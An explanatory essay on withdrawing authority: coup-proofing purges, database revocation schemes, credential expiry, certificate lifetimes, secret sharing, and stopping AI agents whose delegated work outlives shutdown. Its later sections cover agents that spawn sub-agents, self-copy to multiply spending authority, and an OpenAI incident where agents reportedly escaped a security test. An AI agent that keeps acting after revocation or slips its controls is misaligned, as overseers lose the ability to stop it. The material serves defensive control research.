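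Braithwaite and Sudduth suggest that removing a general signals strength to the rebels, and that a leader who has watched his officers in a war knows which ones the army can do without. After Angola's civil war ended in 2002, President José Eduardo dos Santos dismissed several top officers, including the army chief of staff, and the rebels did not resume fighting. But the rebel leader, Jonas Savimbi, had died at the end of the war, and his death may explain the peace better than the dismissals do. Leaders may also wait until they feel secure before dismissing generals, in which case the security would explain both the dismissals and the peace.

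Removing a whole group may be more dangerous than removing individuals. In a study of sub-Saharan Africa, Roessler found that rulers who expelled rivals and members of those rivals' ethnic groups from government faced fewer coup attempts but a higher risk of civil war. People with no way back into the government have more reason to fight it from outside. A general imprisoned alone, by contrast, is in a poor position to join a rebellion.

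A successful purge can also leave the ruler with too much power. Officers who could overthrow him give him a reason to keep his promises and avoid reckless decisions. Sudduth cites research by Weeks suggesting that leaders who no longer face this threat are more likely to start costly wars.

### Why rulers who purge last longer

Easton and Siverson (2018) proposed in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état* that leaders who survive a coup attempt stay in power longer if they purge more severely. Goldring and Matthews cite this work as initial evidence that purges help dictators stay in office. That is plausible, since a purge removes known plotters and frightens others. But secure rulers can purge more safely than insecure ones, so rulers who purge would last longer even if purging had no effect.

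Suppose there are 100 strong rulers and 100 weak ones. Over ten years, 90% of the strong and 50% of the weak survive, whether or not they purge. If 80 of the strong rulers purge but only 20 of the weak ones do, then 72 + 10 = 82 of the 100 rulers who purge will survive. Of the 100 who do not, only 18 + 40 = 58 will. The gap is 24 percentage points, although purging has no effect. If purging reduced every ruler's chance of survival by 5 points, 77 of those who purged would survive, still far more than the 58 among those who did not.

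Studying only leaders who have survived a coup attempt does not remove this problem. A leader who defeats a small, badly planned coup may be strong enough to arrest hundreds of people, while one who barely survives may have to bargain with the officers who saved him. The first would probably last longer even without the arrests. Time in office matters too, because a leader who loses power after a month has had little opportunity to purge anyone.

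Statistical adjustment can help if researchers can measure a ruler's strength. In Sudduth's data, with controls for factors such as military spending, political parties and how the leader came to power, purges had no significant effect on the chance of losing office in a coup. The estimate is compatible with anything from about 20% lower odds to almost three times the odds. It also concerns the risk in a single year, whereas in Sudduth's theory the benefit of a purge comes later. Baturo and Olar found that dismissing ministers was associated with more coup attempts, which is further reason to doubt that removal generally makes rulers safer.

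The records also miss some of the purges that went worst. If officers hear of a ruler's plans and overthrow him first, he may never complete a removal, so a list of purges will leave him out. A dataset for the thirteenth century, if one existed, might list Turanshah as a sultan who lost power without having purged anyone.

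## Revocation and expiry of access

Someone with access to a system can pass some of it to another person, program or agent, which security engineers call delegation. When a company closes an administrator's account, the people she let into the system may therefore still have access, much as a ruler who dismisses a general may still face the officers the general appointed.

### Who keeps access when a grant ends

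Suppose A owns a database and gives B and C access to it, along with the right to grant access to others. B and C then each grant access to D.

```
        A
      /   \
     B     C
      \   /
        D
```

If A withdraws B's access, D keeps access through C's grant, which doesn't depend on B. Without C's grant, D's access would come only from B, and A would have to choose whether D should lose it too.

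The right choice depends on why B is losing access. In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini contrast an employee who moves to another position with one who has abused her rights. The company can leave in place the access that the transferred employee granted to others, since nothing suggests that she granted it badly. It has good reason to revoke the access that the abusive employee granted, because she may have let in accomplices.

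A company can also make D's access depend on both grants. For example, it might let D delete records only if B and C both approve. D then loses that power as soon as either of them withdraws approval. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, represent both arrangements by listing every minimal set of approvals that would give D access. When either approval is enough, the list contains two sets, {B} and {C}. When D needs both, it contains one set, {B, C}. D loses access once every set on the list is missing an approval.

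Suppose D has already set up an overnight job using B's grant. Under Zhu and Wang's approach, the job may continue only if the system explicitly moves it to C's grant. Otherwise the job would keep running on B's authority under D's name. The same risk arises when AI agents delegate to other agents.

### How far a revocation reaches

In *Revocations* (2001), Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues classified the ways of withdrawing access by their propagation, dominance and resilience. Cramer and Casini say the classification was based on methods that database systems already used.

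*Propagation* describes whether revoking one person's access also affects people further down the chain. A local revocation of B's access affects only B, while a global one also cancels any access B granted. D, who was granted access by both B and C, keeps it after a global revocation only because of C's grant.

*Dominance* concerns other grants to the same person. If B weakly revokes D's access, D keeps what C granted. A strong revocation also overrides other grantors, but only those whose own rights depend on the person revoking. A can therefore override both B and C, but B can't override C.

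*Resilience* determines whether the revocation lasts. If A only deletes D's access, C can grant it again. A can prevent this with a negative authorization, a ban that overrides every grant to D, old or new, until A lifts it. A company can also impose a ban in advance, for example to keep a dismissed contractor out of systems he has never used.

Two options on each of the three dimensions give eight kinds of revocation. The mildest, a weak local deletion, might be appropriate when an administrator changes jobs, and a strong global ban when one has stolen data. Not every dimension applies to every system. *Revocation in the privilege calculus* describes a system that creates permissions through certificates, where resilience has no role.

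Cramer and Casini found that some of the eight revocation schemes can give access to the wrong people or take it from the right ones. Suppose A has granted access to both B and C. B is about to grant C access as well, and A is about to revoke B's access with a strong global deletion. C keeps access if A acts first but loses it if B does. Yet a strong revocation should differ from a weak one only when someone besides A has also granted B access, and here nobody has. By the same logic, a disloyal B who expected dismissal could grant access to every colleague, so that A's revocation would lock them all out.

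The order of events can matter even when the authority uses a ban. Suppose C is absent, access runs from A to B to D, and D has passed it on to another user, E. B wants to delete D's access, and A wants to ban D without affecting anyone further down. If A acts first, the system creates a new grant directly from A to E, so E keeps access even after B deletes D's, but if B acts first, E loses access. To handle such cases correctly, the authority needs a record of who granted and withdrew what, in order, as well as a list of who has access now.

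The power to revoke can itself be abused. In another of Cramer and Casini's examples, A grants access to B and gives C the right to make strong revocations. C uses that right to delete B's access. A later decides that C can't be trusted and withdraws C's right, but B remains locked out until someone grants access again, because the deletion left no trace of the original grant.

Cramer and Casini propose that C's strong revocation suspend B's access without deleting the grant, so that B's access returns automatically when A withdraws C's right. Hagström and colleagues did not want any revocation to leave someone with more access than before, since that is an odd result for a safety measure. Cramer and Casini accept it in this one situation because otherwise the decisions of C, a distrusted official, would stand after he had lost his power.

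They also reject resilient weak revocations as contradictory, because a weak revocation leaves other people's grants in place and a resilient one overrules them. Their own framework distinguishes three degrees of dominance, the strongest of which overrides every grantor, even those who don't depend on the person revoking. Combining these degrees with the framework's other distinctions gives twelve types of revocation, of which they keep ten.

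### Three delays before access ends

Even a well-chosen revocation takes time, because the authority has to detect a problem, decide what to do about it, and get every system that accepts the credential to stop accepting it. The time to revocation is the sum of the detection, decision and propagation delays.

Suppose a thief copies an administrator's key on 1 March. Her company notices on 21 March, takes a day to confirm the theft, and needs another hour to update its systems to reject the key. By then the thief has had the key for 21 days and an hour. Cutting the update to a minute would save only 59 minutes, while detecting the theft in half the time would save ten days.

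A company takes longer to decide whether to revoke access if it investigates an alarm while the account stays open. Suppose one alarm in twenty is genuine, a real intruder would do $100,000 of damage during an hour's investigation, and locking the account for that hour would cost $1,000 in lost work. Waiting would cost an average of $5,000 per alarm, so the company should lock the account first and investigate afterwards. This is easier with revocation than with removal, because the company can reopen an account in minutes if the alarm is false.

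How quickly a revocation takes full effect depends on how many places accept the credential and how often each one checks that it is still valid. A door lock that downloads its list of cancelled badges every night may admit a dismissed employee for almost 24 hours after the badge is cancelled. A computer that checks only at login may leave a session running after somebody closes the account.

Delegation increases the number of accounts that a revocation may have to close. If B has granted access to three people, each of them has granted it to three more, and each of those to another three, a global revocation has to close B's account and 39 others. A company that closes each account correctly 99% of the time would still have a 33% chance of leaving at least one of the 40 open.

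### The Akhter brothers

When a contractor dismissed Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in February 2025, it had only two people's access to revoke, and it failed to revoke one's. It had already been slow to detect their past convictions. Both brothers pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015, and a court sentenced Muneeb to three years and three months in prison and Sohaib to two years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The contractor hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib the following March, so Muneeb had worked there for more than 16 months when it dismissed them. Sims's *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* identifies the contractor as Opexus and reports that the company admitted its background checks had not gone deep enough.

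Muneeb allegedly deleted roughly 96 databases in the hour after the meeting, including a live one belonging to the Department of Homeland Security. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, he deleted that one at about 4:58 p.m., roughly eight minutes after the dismissal. A minute later he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

Many of the databases held freedom-of-information records and sensitive investigative files, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's December 2025 press release, *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*.

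Besides Muneeb's account, a DHS laptop and a government identity card also needed to be taken back. The indictment alleges that he tried at least three times to get into the laptop on 20 February and took the card with him when he drove to Texas four days later.

He had also allegedly transferred about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the contractor's network. They belonged to users of a public Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) website, and closing Muneeb's account would not have changed them. He tried them elsewhere and got into victims' email accounts hundreds of times, according to the indictment. On 1 December 2025, more than nine months after his dismissal, he allegedly used a victim's airline miles to book a ticket.

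The indictment also charges Sohaib with trafficking in a password on 1 February, more than two weeks before the dismissal. The password allegedly opened both a company computer that the EEOC used and a victim's email account. Revoking the brothers' access promptly on 18 February would probably have saved the databases, but it could not have prevented the alleged password trafficking.

Both brothers signed plea agreements on 15 April 2026, but only Muneeb pleaded guilty. When the judge asked Sohaib whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, he answered "no" and withdrew, according to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. The court ruled on 1 May that prosecutors could use the statement of facts he had signed, as long as they did not mention the plea. His conviction later that month included the password charge.

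The Justice Department announced that Sohaib would be sentenced on 9 September and faced a maximum penalty of 21 years. Its case page, updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 without naming either brother. According to Sims, Muneeb has written to the court from prison to try to withdraw his plea.

### Letting access run out

Revocation failed in Muneeb's case because somebody had to remember to do it. Expiry ends a credential's validity automatically at a time set in advance, so access ends even if the authority does nothing.

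If nobody checks for revocation, a thief can use a stolen credential until it expires. If he is equally likely to steal it at any point in its lifetime *L*, he can use it for *L*/2 on average and *L* at most. For a 90-day key, that is 45 days on average and 90 at most.

Revocation shortens this if it takes effect before the credential expires. Let *T* be the time from theft to revocation. If *T* is less than *L*, there is a chance of *T*/*L* that the credential expires first, after *T*/2 on average. Otherwise the thief keeps it for the whole of *T*. His average time is therefore

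(*T*/*L*)·(*T*/2) + (1 − *T*/*L*)·*T* = *T* − *T*²/(2*L*)

The table below compares the two methods when revocation takes ten days.

| Lifetime of the credential | Average use by the thief, expiry only | Average use by the thief, with revocation after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 182.5 days | 9.9 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 9.4 days |
| 47 days | 23.5 days | 8.9 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
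| 1 day | 0.5 days | 0.5 days |

The one-week credential always expires before the company reacts, so revoking it makes no difference, whereas revoking the one-year credential makes a great difference. Short lifetimes therefore help most when an organisation is slow to notice thefts.

A few long-lived credentials can undo much of the benefit of short expiry times. Suppose a company has ten credentials, of which nine last a day and one lasts a year, and a thief is equally likely to steal any of them at any point in its life. Without revocation, the stolen credential works for another 18.7 days on average, and the year-long credential accounts for almost all of that.

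Short lifetimes offer less protection against an operator who acts at once. If Muneeb Akhter's access had expired every hour and he had been dismissed at a random point within the hour, he would still have had an average of about 24 minutes to delete databases, enough for about 42 at the alleged pace. Only expiry within six minutes of his dismissal would have stopped him before the first deletion, so the contractor still needed to revoke his access.

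The effectiveness of expiry also depends on who controls renewal. A thief who can renew a stolen credential can keep using it indefinitely, and so can a dismissed employee if the system renews everyone's access automatically. Renewal has to depend on something the holder can't alter, such as a current staff list kept by another department.

Zhu and Wang observe that short-lived credentials can limit how long authority survives after its controller has lost contact. This works only if the system checks the credential every time the authority is used. An administrator might use a one-hour credential to schedule a job that runs every night. If the job never checks the credential again, it will keep running after the credential expires or is revoked.

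If a revocation message gets lost, someone keeps access they should have lost, whereas credentials that expire lock out legitimate users when the renewal service goes down. With one-hour credentials, a two-hour outage would lock out everyone, including the engineers who need to repair the service. Organisations can keep an emergency credential that doesn't expire, but its holder is then a privileged operator whose access isn't controlled by expiry.

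### Certificates that outlive their keys

A website uses a certificate to prove its identity to visitors' browsers. The certificate links the site's name to a cryptographic key, and the site keeps the private half secret. A thief who copies the private half can impersonate the site.

A browser can read the expiry date in a certificate, but it needs outside information to find out whether the certificate has been revoked. It can download a list of revoked certificates or query the organisation that issued the certificate. If it gets no answer, it can refuse the connection, but then a fault at the issuer makes legitimate websites unreachable. It can instead accept the certificate, but this gives little protection against the thieves best placed to exploit a stolen key, because they control the victim's network connection and can block the query.

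The Heartbleed flaw, disclosed in 2014, made this a practical problem because it could expose private keys held in the memory of web servers. Site owners could protect against further leaks by repairing the software and getting a new certificate with a new key. But anyone who had already copied the old key could keep using the old certificate until it expired, except against browsers that detected its revocation.

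If revocation takes ten days and only half of all browsers check for it, a stolen key for a one-year certificate works for an average of about 96 days (9.9 days in browsers that check and 182.5 in those that don't). With a 47-day certificate, the average is about 16 days under the same assumptions. Shorter lifetimes protect people whose browsers never check, even before every browser maker solves the revocation problem. The industry has adopted a schedule that reduces the longest permitted lifetime to 47 days in 2029.

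Renewing certificates more often creates more chances for mistakes. An organisation with 1,000 websites renews 1,000 certificates a year if each lasts 365 days, and about 7,800 if each lasts 47. If one renewal in a thousand fails and takes a site offline, the organisation will have about eight such failures a year instead of one. Few organisations could do that many renewals by hand. Software can do them, but a program that can obtain certificates for all of an organisation's websites is itself a privileged component, and an attacker who takes it over doesn't need to steal individual keys.

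A site also has to replace its key when it renews its certificate. If it reuses the old key, a thief who has copied that key can use the new certificate too.

### When the new password resembles the old one

Computers can generate a new key unrelated to the previous one, but people who must change a password every 90 days may find that harder. An employee might replace "Harbour7" with "Harbour8", and a thief who knows the old password would need few guesses to find the new one.

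Let *q* be the chance that the thief guesses the next password from the last, and suppose that he loses access for good the first time he fails. He can use the original password for *L*/2 on average, and each successful guess gives him another full period. His total is therefore

*L*/2 + *L*·*q*/(1 − *q*)

If the thief can never guess the next password, a 90-day limit leaves him with 45 days of access on average. If he succeeds one time in ten, he has 55 days, and if he succeeds half the time, he has 135. In this model, changing passwords more often would reduce his average access as long as *q*, his chance of guessing the next password, stayed the same. But people who must choose a new password every month may make smaller changes than people who do it once a year, which would raise *q*. If cutting the period from 90 days to 30 raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.8, the thief's average would stay at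 135 days, and employees would have three times as many passwords to remember.

A limit on failed login attempts lowers *q*, since the thief can try only a few variations. The limit doesn't help if he has stolen the company's file of scrambled passwords, because he can then test guesses on his own computer without logging in.

The company could instead require a change only when it has evidence of a theft. This spares honest users routine changes and gives them a clear reason to choose a completely different password. However, a thief who left no evidence could keep using the stolen password indefinitely. Scheduled changes are meant to stop such thieves, but they work only to the extent that the new password is hard to guess. A password manager that generates random passwords brings *q* close to zero, which makes either policy more effective.

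Neither policy would fully protect people who reuse passwords. If the EEOC had made everyone on Muneeb Akhter's alleged list change their password on its website, the old passwords would still have opened any email or airline accounts where people had also used them.

### Renewing the pieces of a key

Some keys are hard to replace on a schedule. A company that changes the key to its encrypted archive may have to decrypt and re-encrypt every file. With proactive secret sharing, the company can keep the same key. It splits the key into shares, gives each share to a different holder, and has the holders renew their shares at regular intervals so that stolen shares go out of date.

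For example, suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The company picks a random line that has the value 7 at *x* = 0, such as 7 + 4*x*. It calculates the line's values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 and divides each by 11, and the remainders 0, 4 and 8 are the three shares. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, but one share alone is compatible with every possible key from 0 to 10.

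To renew the shares, the holders add a random line that is zero at *x* = 0, such as 5*x*. This adds 5, 10 and 4 to the shares, again keeping remainders, and the new shares are 5, 3 and 1. They lie on the line 7 + 9*x*, which still gives 7 at *x* = 0. An intruder who stole the first holder's share before the renewal and the second holder's share after it has 0 and 3, and would calculate the key as 8 instead of 7. He can't correct the error because he doesn't know which line the holders added. In practice, each holder contributes such a random line, so that none of them knows the total. They all then erase their old shares.

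Suppose five people each hold a share of a key, any three shares can recover it, and an intruder has a 10% chance of breaking into each holder's computer in any month. If the shares never change, he can collect them over time, and has an 86% chance of having at least three after a year. If the holders renew their shares every month, he needs to get three within the same month, and his chance over the year falls to about 10%.

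This calculation assumes that the holders remove any intruder from their computers before each renewal, because an intruder who remains would receive the new share too. It also assumes that the break-ins are independent. If all five computers run the same software, one flaw could expose three shares at once.

The company has to guard against loss as well as theft. If three of the five holders lose their shares or refuse to use them, the remaining two cannot recover the key, and the company is locked out as San Francisco was. A lower threshold would make a lockout less likely, but an intruder would need fewer shares to recover the key.

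Renewing the shares does not stop the holders themselves from misusing the key, since any three who agree to do so have current shares. The company could make it harder for three holders to agree by changing who holds the shares, as networks do when they choose new committees at random. But a former holder who kept an old share might combine it with others from the same period, so the company would still depend on enough holders having erased their old shares.

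## Withdrawing authority from AI agents

A dismissed administrator may have given a few colleagues access to the systems she ran. An AI agent can pass on its access far more often, because it routinely hands parts of a task to other agents or programs. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, South (2025) warns that agents which create sub-agents produce complicated chains of authority, with no clear way to narrow access at each step. A company that wants to withdraw an agent's authority has to follow those chains, because shutting down the agent does not revoke the access it has passed on.

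### What survives when an agent stops

Suppose a company gives an agent a token, a temporary credential, and asks it to pay overdue invoices. The agent asks a second agent, which belongs to a bookkeeping firm, to pay the foreign suppliers. The first agent then queues an $8,000 payment at the bank. It also schedules a job to pay newly due invoices at 2 a.m. every night, and obtains a second credential so that the job can log in. At noon an employee notices that some of the invoices are false.

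She can cancel the task, end the process (the program running on the company's own computer) or revoke the token.

| What the task created | After she cancels the task | After the process ends | After she revokes the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask at the bookkeeping firm | May continue, because cancelling is only a request | Continues | Continues if it has its own credential |
| Payment in the bank's queue | Stays in the queue | Stays in the queue | Goes through unless the bank checks the token again |
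| Nightly job | Runs at 2 a.m. | Runs at 2 a.m. | Runs at 2 a.m. with the second credential |
| Second credential | Still works | Still works | Still works unless the issuer also cancels credentials that came from the first |

Even if she did all three, the nightly job would still run, because it doesn't depend on the original process and it logs in with a credential that nobody has revoked.

Cancelling achieves so little partly by design. Zhu and Wang note that cancellation in both the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other, is an attempt to stop a task and doesn't guarantee that all the underlying work has stopped. This is reasonable, since a remote service may be halfway through something it can't reverse, but an employee who sees "cancelled" on her screen may not realise that some work could still be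 running. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none fully delivered the guarantee implied by its functions for stopping or pausing an agent.

Revoking an agent's token has no effect at a service that never checks it again. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel requests the agent has already submitted, and that preventing their effects requires the cooperation of the service carrying them out. If the agent has already sent a confidential file to an outsider, no later step can undo the disclosure.

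### Closing every path from one grant

In September 2026, Zhu and Wang proposed *root-scoped quiescence*, a way to establish that an agent's authority has actually ended. The root is the company's original grant, from which the agent and everything it set up derive their access. A system is quiescent with respect to that grant when nothing can act under it any more.

The company first retires the root grant by recording its end in a permanent ledger. If the current grant is version 4, the ledger moves to version 5, and version 4 can never become valid again, even if the ledger crashes and restarts. The same entry fixes the list of services the agent's work could reach and the list of messages already in transit between them.

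From that moment, the system that issues credentials no longer creates, renews, passes on or enlarges any access under version 4, so the agent can't respond to the shutdown by recruiting more sub-agents. But the sub-agents it already has can still use the access they hold.

Every service that can act for the agent (here the bank, the scheduler and the bookkeeping firm) therefore has to install a barrier against version 4. Each must check the barrier immediately before an action becomes final. Suppose the company retires the grant at 12:00:00 and the bank installs its barrier at 12:00:20. A payment the bank accepted at 12:00:10 stands, and the bank has to issue a receipt for it. The bank rejects a payment that arrives at 12:00:30. It uses the order of entries in its own log to decide whether a payment came before the barrier, because its clock may not match the company's.

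The company also has to account for messages in transit. If the bookkeeping firm checks its outgoing messages just after sending a payment instruction, and the bank checks its incoming messages just before the instruction arrives, both can truthfully report that nothing is outstanding while a payment is on its way. To catch such messages, the protocol gives each one its own identity and requires proof that the recipient accepted it into a known task, that a barrier rejected it, or that it expired. Comparing totals would not be enough, because if one of ten messages went missing and another arrived twice, the bank would still count ten.

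Finally, the company collects signed reports from all the services and reaches one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that every path on the list has closed. "Not quiescent" means that someone has found work that can still act, such as a nightly job. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because the bookkeeping firm hasn't replied. However long the company waits, it never treats a missing reply as evidence of quiescence. If one service reports live work and another doesn't answer, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the live work rules out quiescence whatever the missing report contains.

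Tasks that the company has explicitly moved to another valid grant, like the overnight job in the database example, don't prevent a "quiescent" verdict.

### Tests without a real bank

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 cases on a local system with imitation services. In the most informative cases, a worker program had already scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. In two of them, the controller only cancelled the task, and the action went through even though the worker had acknowledged the cancellation. In a third, the controller retired the root grant but installed no barrier, and the action also went through. In two further cases, the controller retired the grant and installed a barrier, and the service rejected the action. It also did so after a restart, and when a second program tried to act on an out-of-date copy of the ledger.

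The cases differed only in the barrier, so the comparison shows that the barrier is what stops late actions. All 17 cases came out as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checking program confirmed all 17 results and rejected all 44 records in which they had planted errors.

These perfect scores show that the software does what its designers intended, in situations they chose. They don't measure how often real agents leave work behind, or show whether a real bank or cloud company could install such barriers. Zhu and Wang also didn't run the cases in which a process ends or someone revokes a token. They argue from the definitions of those actions that work can survive them, as in the invoice example.

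The guarantee covers only registered services. If the invoice agent had opened an account with an unregistered payment company, the verdict could be "quiescent" while payments from that account continued. A registered service that can't install a barrier or list its unfinished work is less dangerous, because the verdict is then "indeterminate" and the company at least knows there may be a problem. But the verdict may stay "indeterminate" forever. If the bookkeeping firm permanently lost its connection, the company might have to contain the risk another way, perhaps by asking the bank to freeze the account.

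### A revocation that arrives and changes nothing

An experiment in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026), run on real networked computers, shows why a company should ask for evidence from the services themselves. It studied gateways, the checkpoints through which agents reach their tools. A gateway often keeps its own copy of an agent's permissions, so it can't enforce a revocation until it learns of the change.

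Revocation can be divided into six stages. The issuer records the decision, puts a message in its queue and gets an acknowledgement from the receiving server, which then stores the message. In the fifth stage every gateway starts refusing the agent, and in the sixth an independent check finds that none of the forbidden actions took effect. A company that looks only at the first four stages can't tell whether the revocation has worked, because it would see the same evidence if a gateway had never received the revocation.

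In the experiment, two servers received revocations and each passed them on to four gateways. Liu and colleagues blocked the connection between one server and its gateways but left everything else running. That server acknowledged and stored the revocation. The researchers then sent 225 calls through the eight gateways. Each call would create a file or a database record, and 112 took effect. No calls took effect when both servers could reach their gateways, or after the researchers restored the connection.

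The result was identical in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 on a second set of computers, because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the four isolated gateways. The 50% failure rate reflects that design and can't be used to estimate how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment does show that a company can have confirmation of delivery while half of its gateways are still open.

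The researchers also tested a working agent that chose each step after seeing the result of the last. It attempted ten tasks twice under each condition, and they revoked its access after its first call. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls, all of which failed. When the revocation had reached storage but not the gateways, it made 344 more calls, 145 of which changed files or databases. An agent whose calls fail probably gives up sooner, so the number of refusals greatly understates what a revocation prevents.

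### Withdrawing one delegation

Retiring a root grant ends everything that depends on it, which is often more than a company wants. For example, it may only want to stop its scheduling agent from giving work to its document agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define precisely who should lose access in such a case. Their method treats agents as points on a graph like the one for database grants, and each delegation as an arrow. If *G* is the whole graph, *e* is the arrow that the company withdraws, and reach(*G*) is the set of agents with an unbroken path from a root, then the agents to cut off are

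reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ {*e*})

In words, these are the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it.

Suppose the scheduling agent and the billing agent both delegate to the document agent, which delegates to a translation agent. Withdrawing the scheduling agent's delegation should then cut off neither the document agent nor the translation agent, just as D kept access through C in the database example. A simpler system that cuts off the document agent and everything below it would stop two agents that the billing department still needs.

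A company can also cut off too few agents. If the document agent has no other source of authority, and the translation agent belongs to a different company, a system that searches only its own company's records will stop the document agent but miss the translation agent. Checking simultaneous revocations separately causes another error. If the company withdraws both delegations to the document agent at once, and the system checks each as though the other were still in place, both agents will keep working without valid authority.

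Liu and colleagues replayed 500 runs made with LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, from 25 combinations of workflow and input. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. Such agents are therefore easy to find, though a sample of 25 is weak evidence about business use in general. VERA preserved access in all 320 cases where the simpler system would have cut off an agent that had another valid source. This result was almost guaranteed, because the definition requires preserving such agents. In artificial networks, the simpler system wrongly cut off an average of about 6 agents in networks of 100, and up to about 80 in networks of 2,000.

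The definition assumes that one valid delegation is enough, so it doesn't fit an arrangement in which two departments must both approve. It also covers only permission. If the company is withdrawing the scheduling agent's delegation because an attacker took that agent over, the document agent may still be carrying out the attacker's instructions, and the billing agent's valid delegation will keep the document agent running. The company should then stop the document agent first and decide afterwards what to restore. VERA also leaves the delivery of revocations to other systems, so a correct list of agents to cut off could still get no further than the servers in the gateway experiment.

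### Suspension, retirement and agents nobody registered

A company needs a way to suspend an agent's access without erasing it, so that it can stop the agent first and decide later whether to restore it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) proposes that an agent's credentials should always be in one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. A suspended agent is like an employee whose company has locked her accounts during an inquiry. Retiring an agent ends its access permanently but, unlike deleting its identity, keeps the records, so investigators can still find out who authorised what.

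Some events that should trigger revocation also apply to people, such as the end of a task, a leaked credential or unusual behaviour. Others have no close human equivalent. Surapani and colleagues include changes to the agent's model or to its prompt, the instructions that guide it, because the agent may behave differently after either change than it did when a manager approved it. An agent approved to read a calendar may also gain access to email or payments without anyone altering its code, and Surapani and colleagues recommend that a company approve it again when that happens. These recommendations come from a review of 89 sources, which does not test whether companies that follow them have fewer incidents.

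None of this helps with what Surapani and colleagues call shadow agents, which people in an organisation use without registering them. An employee might connect one to her email with her own login, or give it a key that several programs share. The email service can then identify only the login or the key. Revoking a shared key also stops every other program that depends on it. The company can't list an agent it hasn't discovered, and a "quiescent" verdict won't cover that agent. Stricter rules may make this worse by giving employees more reason to avoid registration, so the review advises making the approved route the easier one.

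### Agents that copy or change themselves

Registration is harder when agents create new versions of themselves. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) consider an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and makes two modified copies of itself. If both copies inherit its permissions, together they can spend 200 units without either exceeding its limit.

Under these rules, a fork divides an agent's authority among its successors instead of giving each a full copy. If the original agent has already used 30 out of 100, its two successors share the remaining 70, perhaps as 40 and 30, and the original loses its access in the same step. Some permissions can go to only one successor.

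Dividing permissions between two copies of an agent can create a different danger. If one can read customer records and the other can send messages to outsiders, together they could leak the records, even though the company never gave any agent permission to do that. The rules therefore require a single grant to cover the whole action, including which information goes where and for what purpose.

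When a company revokes an agent's grant, every descendant that depends on the grant loses its authority too. If a copy was offline at the time, or starts up a month later, its access fails when it tries to act through a registered service. It can continue only under a new grant from a source that doesn't depend on the revoked grant.

Restoring an old version of an agent doesn't restore its old authority. If an update makes an agent behave badly and engineers go back to last week's version, the restored version counts as a new agent under these rules and needs a new grant of authority, even though its files are identical to those the company approved. Otherwise, restoring a backup would bring back money the agent had already spent, or permissions the company had withdrawn for good reason. An agent also can't approve its own successor, even through several certifiers that appear separate, if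 it controls them all.

Zhu and Wang checked 32 decisions on each of two software arrangements, and all 64 results matched their specification. They also got the expected decisions with adapters built around two publicly available self-modifying systems. As with root-scoped quiescence, the tests show that the rules are consistent and that software can apply them. The rules do not determine whether a new version is safe to run, and they apply only to actions that pass through registered services. They also leave the underlying model in place, and withdrawing a whole model is a separate decision.

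### What outsiders are entitled to believe

Even if every barrier works, a company may still be legally bound by an action its agent appeared to have authority to take. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a system in which a registry links each AI agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. Software would check each of the agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms, and revocation would end the agent's authority under those terms. They call this a "legal kill switch".

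At common law, revocation ends an agent's actual authority but not necessarily its *ostensible* authority, which is the authority the company has led others to believe the agent has. Suppose a purchasing agent has ordered steel from the same supplier every month for a year. The company revokes its authority on Monday, but on Tuesday the agent places another order through a channel nobody closed. If the supplier had no way of knowing about the revocation, it may be able to hold the company to the order.

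Companies face the same problem when a sales representative leaves, and they handle it by telling customers. An AI agent may have dealt with thousands of counterparties, some of them other agents, so writing to each one may be impractical. A registry that outsiders consult before every transaction could notify them automatically, but it would do little for a supplier who never checks it. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system among its limits and empirical validation among the open questions.

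A barrier at the supplier's ordering system would stop Tuesday's steel order from going through. Legal revocation affects who pays if the barrier fails, but a company that relies on it alone may still receive the steel.

### Which delay mattered at OpenAI

None of these methods begins until somebody decides to use it. In an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2026, an alert came after about 15 minutes and a person reviewed it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours.

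If all of these times count from the start of the incident, 132 of the 150 minutes (88%) passed between the human review and the stop. The proportion is almost the same if the two and a half hours began with the review. Slow detection therefore accounted for little of the delay. An instant alert would have saved 15 minutes, whereas automatically suspending the run as soon as the alert came would have saved about two and a quarter hours. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds can take almost 800 in 132 minutes.

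It is unclear from the three times how much of the long delay was spent deciding what to do and how much was spent carrying out the decision, and the two problems have different remedies. If staff were unsure whether they had permission to stop an expensive run, OpenAI would need to settle that in advance. If they gave the order promptly and the run took two hours to stop, OpenAI would need better controls. Automatic suspension would deal with the first problem, but it would interrupt honest work whenever the alarm was false.

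Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* reports that OpenAI wanted its new monitoring system to raise alerts within about 30 minutes. The September alert took half that time. But a fast alert doesn't speed up the steps after the review, and a company that judged its response only by the alert target would have counted the incident as a success.

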